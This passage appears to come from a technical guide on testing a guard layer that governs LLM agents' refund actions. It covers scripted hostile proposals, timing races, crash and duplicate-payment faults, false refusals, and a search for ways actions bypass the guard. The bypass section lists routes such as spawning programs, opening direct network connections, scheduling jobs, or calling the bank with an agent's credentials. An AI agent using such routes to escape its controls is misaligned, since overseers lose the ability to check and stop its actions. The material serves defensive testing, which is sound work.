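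Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that detecting a 10-point difference on this benchmark takes about 250 paired tasks, and a 5-point difference about 1,000, but the benchmark has only 114. Of the ten published gains from coordination methods that they list, seven are smaller than 12 points, the upper limit on the gap between the two equivalent versions. Those gains may still be real, since they come from other models and tasks. In a smaller test on airline tasks, the chance differences were close to zero.

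### Sending the layer every kind of proposal

A builder can test the refund layer without a model, because a short program can send the same proposals a model would. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a gate for agent actions and tests it with hostile proposals written directly in code, assuming that a model might propose anything. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) replaces the model with scripted replies to make tests of a whole agent repeatable.

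The refund table has seven states (counting an approved refund with an open payment separately), seven kinds of proposal and six possible senders: Intake, Reviewer, Payer, the payment code, the timer and the supervisor. That makes 294 combinations, of which the table allows 20. A program can send all 294 and confirm that the layer refuses the 274 that the table doesn't allow. This test needs no confidence interval because it covers every combination.

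Amounts and order numbers have too many possible values to test them all, so the program should focus on values at and near the limits. For an order of 40 euros, it would propose approving refunds of 39.99, 40.00 and 40.01 euros. The 40.00 case would expose a guard that wrongly refuses full refunds.

Timing should be tested separately. The script should send Reviewer's approval just after the timer has escalated the request, and repeat a payment that has already gone through. It should also hold one copy of Payer's proposal between the guard and the commit while a second copy commits. A test can force this overlap on every run, whereas two real agents might produce it once in thousands of runs.

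Khan's results show the advantage of scripts. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows run on the LangGraph framework without a model, all 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 actions placed after the approval did. A tester could easily have missed the problem in the 71 benchmark turns with no harmless lookup.

### Looking for ways around the layer

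Even a perfect guard can't stop actions that bypass it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including starting another program, opening a network connection directly and leaving a job with a scheduler. Their tool runs a fixed set of actions, then compares the guard's decision log with a record kept by the operating system. Any action that took effect but isn't in the decision log bypassed the guard. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every guard except one that enforces rules inside the operating system. The test actions covered only four of the paths, so most of that analysis is still untested.

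Such a search can correct a builder's own claims. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls. A claim that every path went through the gateway was withdrawn after a recount found that only 43 of 59 did.

At the refund desk, the tester should log in as Payer, with exactly the credentials that Payer's process holds, and call the bank directly. The tester should then stop the layer and try to pay again. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends both tests before anyone relies on a gate, and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists similar checks for files, network calls and code repositories. The tester can also open a bypass on purpose, as *CONTINUITY* does, to confirm that the test catches the unauthorised action. If the tests find no bypass, they rule out only the routes that the tester checked.

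### Crashes, late answers and wrong refusals

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into a system that carries out agents' actions, including crashes just before and just after an action took effect. A separate record at the receiving end showed what had happened. The full system repeated no action in 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, while each of three simpler versions repeated actions in 117. A version that kept the idempotency keys but never checked with the receiving end after a crash also repeated no action, but all 100 of its crashes after an action left the outcome unknown. A crash test at the refund desk should therefore check both the number of payments in the bank's ledger and whether the shop's record matches the ledger after the restart.

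The stand-in for the bank should also lose some replies, carry out some requests long after the caller has given up, and process some requests twice. In Li's tests, the strongest models almost never duplicated an action when only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, they duplicated it in 74%.

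Where the service accepted idempotency keys, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key in the late-arrival case caused a duplicate. On their own, these trials are consistent with a duplicate rate of up to 0.9%. But Li also proves that it is safe in all these cases to repeat a request with the same key until the service confirms it, provided the service acts on each key at most once. So the shop needs to test whether its bank meets that condition.

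A layer that refuses everything would pass nearly all of these tests, so the tester also has to count the valid proposals that the layer refuses. Xu's system refused none of 1,000 valid actions, but those trials reused six cases. Zero refusals in six independent cases would be consistent with a refusal rate of up to 39%. The rate depends on what real customers ask for, so sampling is the right way to measure it. The shop could send several hundred different past refunds through the layer and have a person examine each refusal.

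### Tests for the refund desk's three rules

No finite test can show that rule 3 holds forever, so the last row tests the version with a deadline. A simulated clock, like the one in Li's tests, lets a test simulate two days in a moment.

| Rule | What the test does | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No payment without an approval of that order and amount | Sends "pay" from every state and sender; changes the order number, or the amount by one cent; signs as Reviewer from Intake; calls the bank with Payer's credentials; stops the layer and tries to pay | The bank has paid nothing |
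| 2. At most one payment per order | Sends the same valid payment twice; sends two at once with the same version; stops the machine after each step from proposal to receipt; loses or delays the bank's reply | The bank has paid exactly once, and the record agrees |
| 3. Every request ends in payment, refusal or escalation | Silences each agent in turn; stops the bank from answering; restarts the layer while a timer is running; moves the clock past every limit | No request is still open |

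When a failure occurs in use, the shop should add it to these tests. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that running the agents again rarely reproduces a failure, because the models' replies and the outside data change. It proposes replaying a recorded run with one component changed. The refund layer makes this easy because it is deterministic.

None of these tests covers Reviewer's judgement, and neither do the machine-checked proofs behind *Agenra* (2026), a system that decides which actions agents may take. The shop can measure that judgement only on a sample, such as 380 different past claims for which people have already settled the right answer. If Reviewer got all of them right, its error rate on similar claims would probably be below 1%. That estimate would apply only until someone changed the model or the prompt, or customers began to send different kinds of claims.
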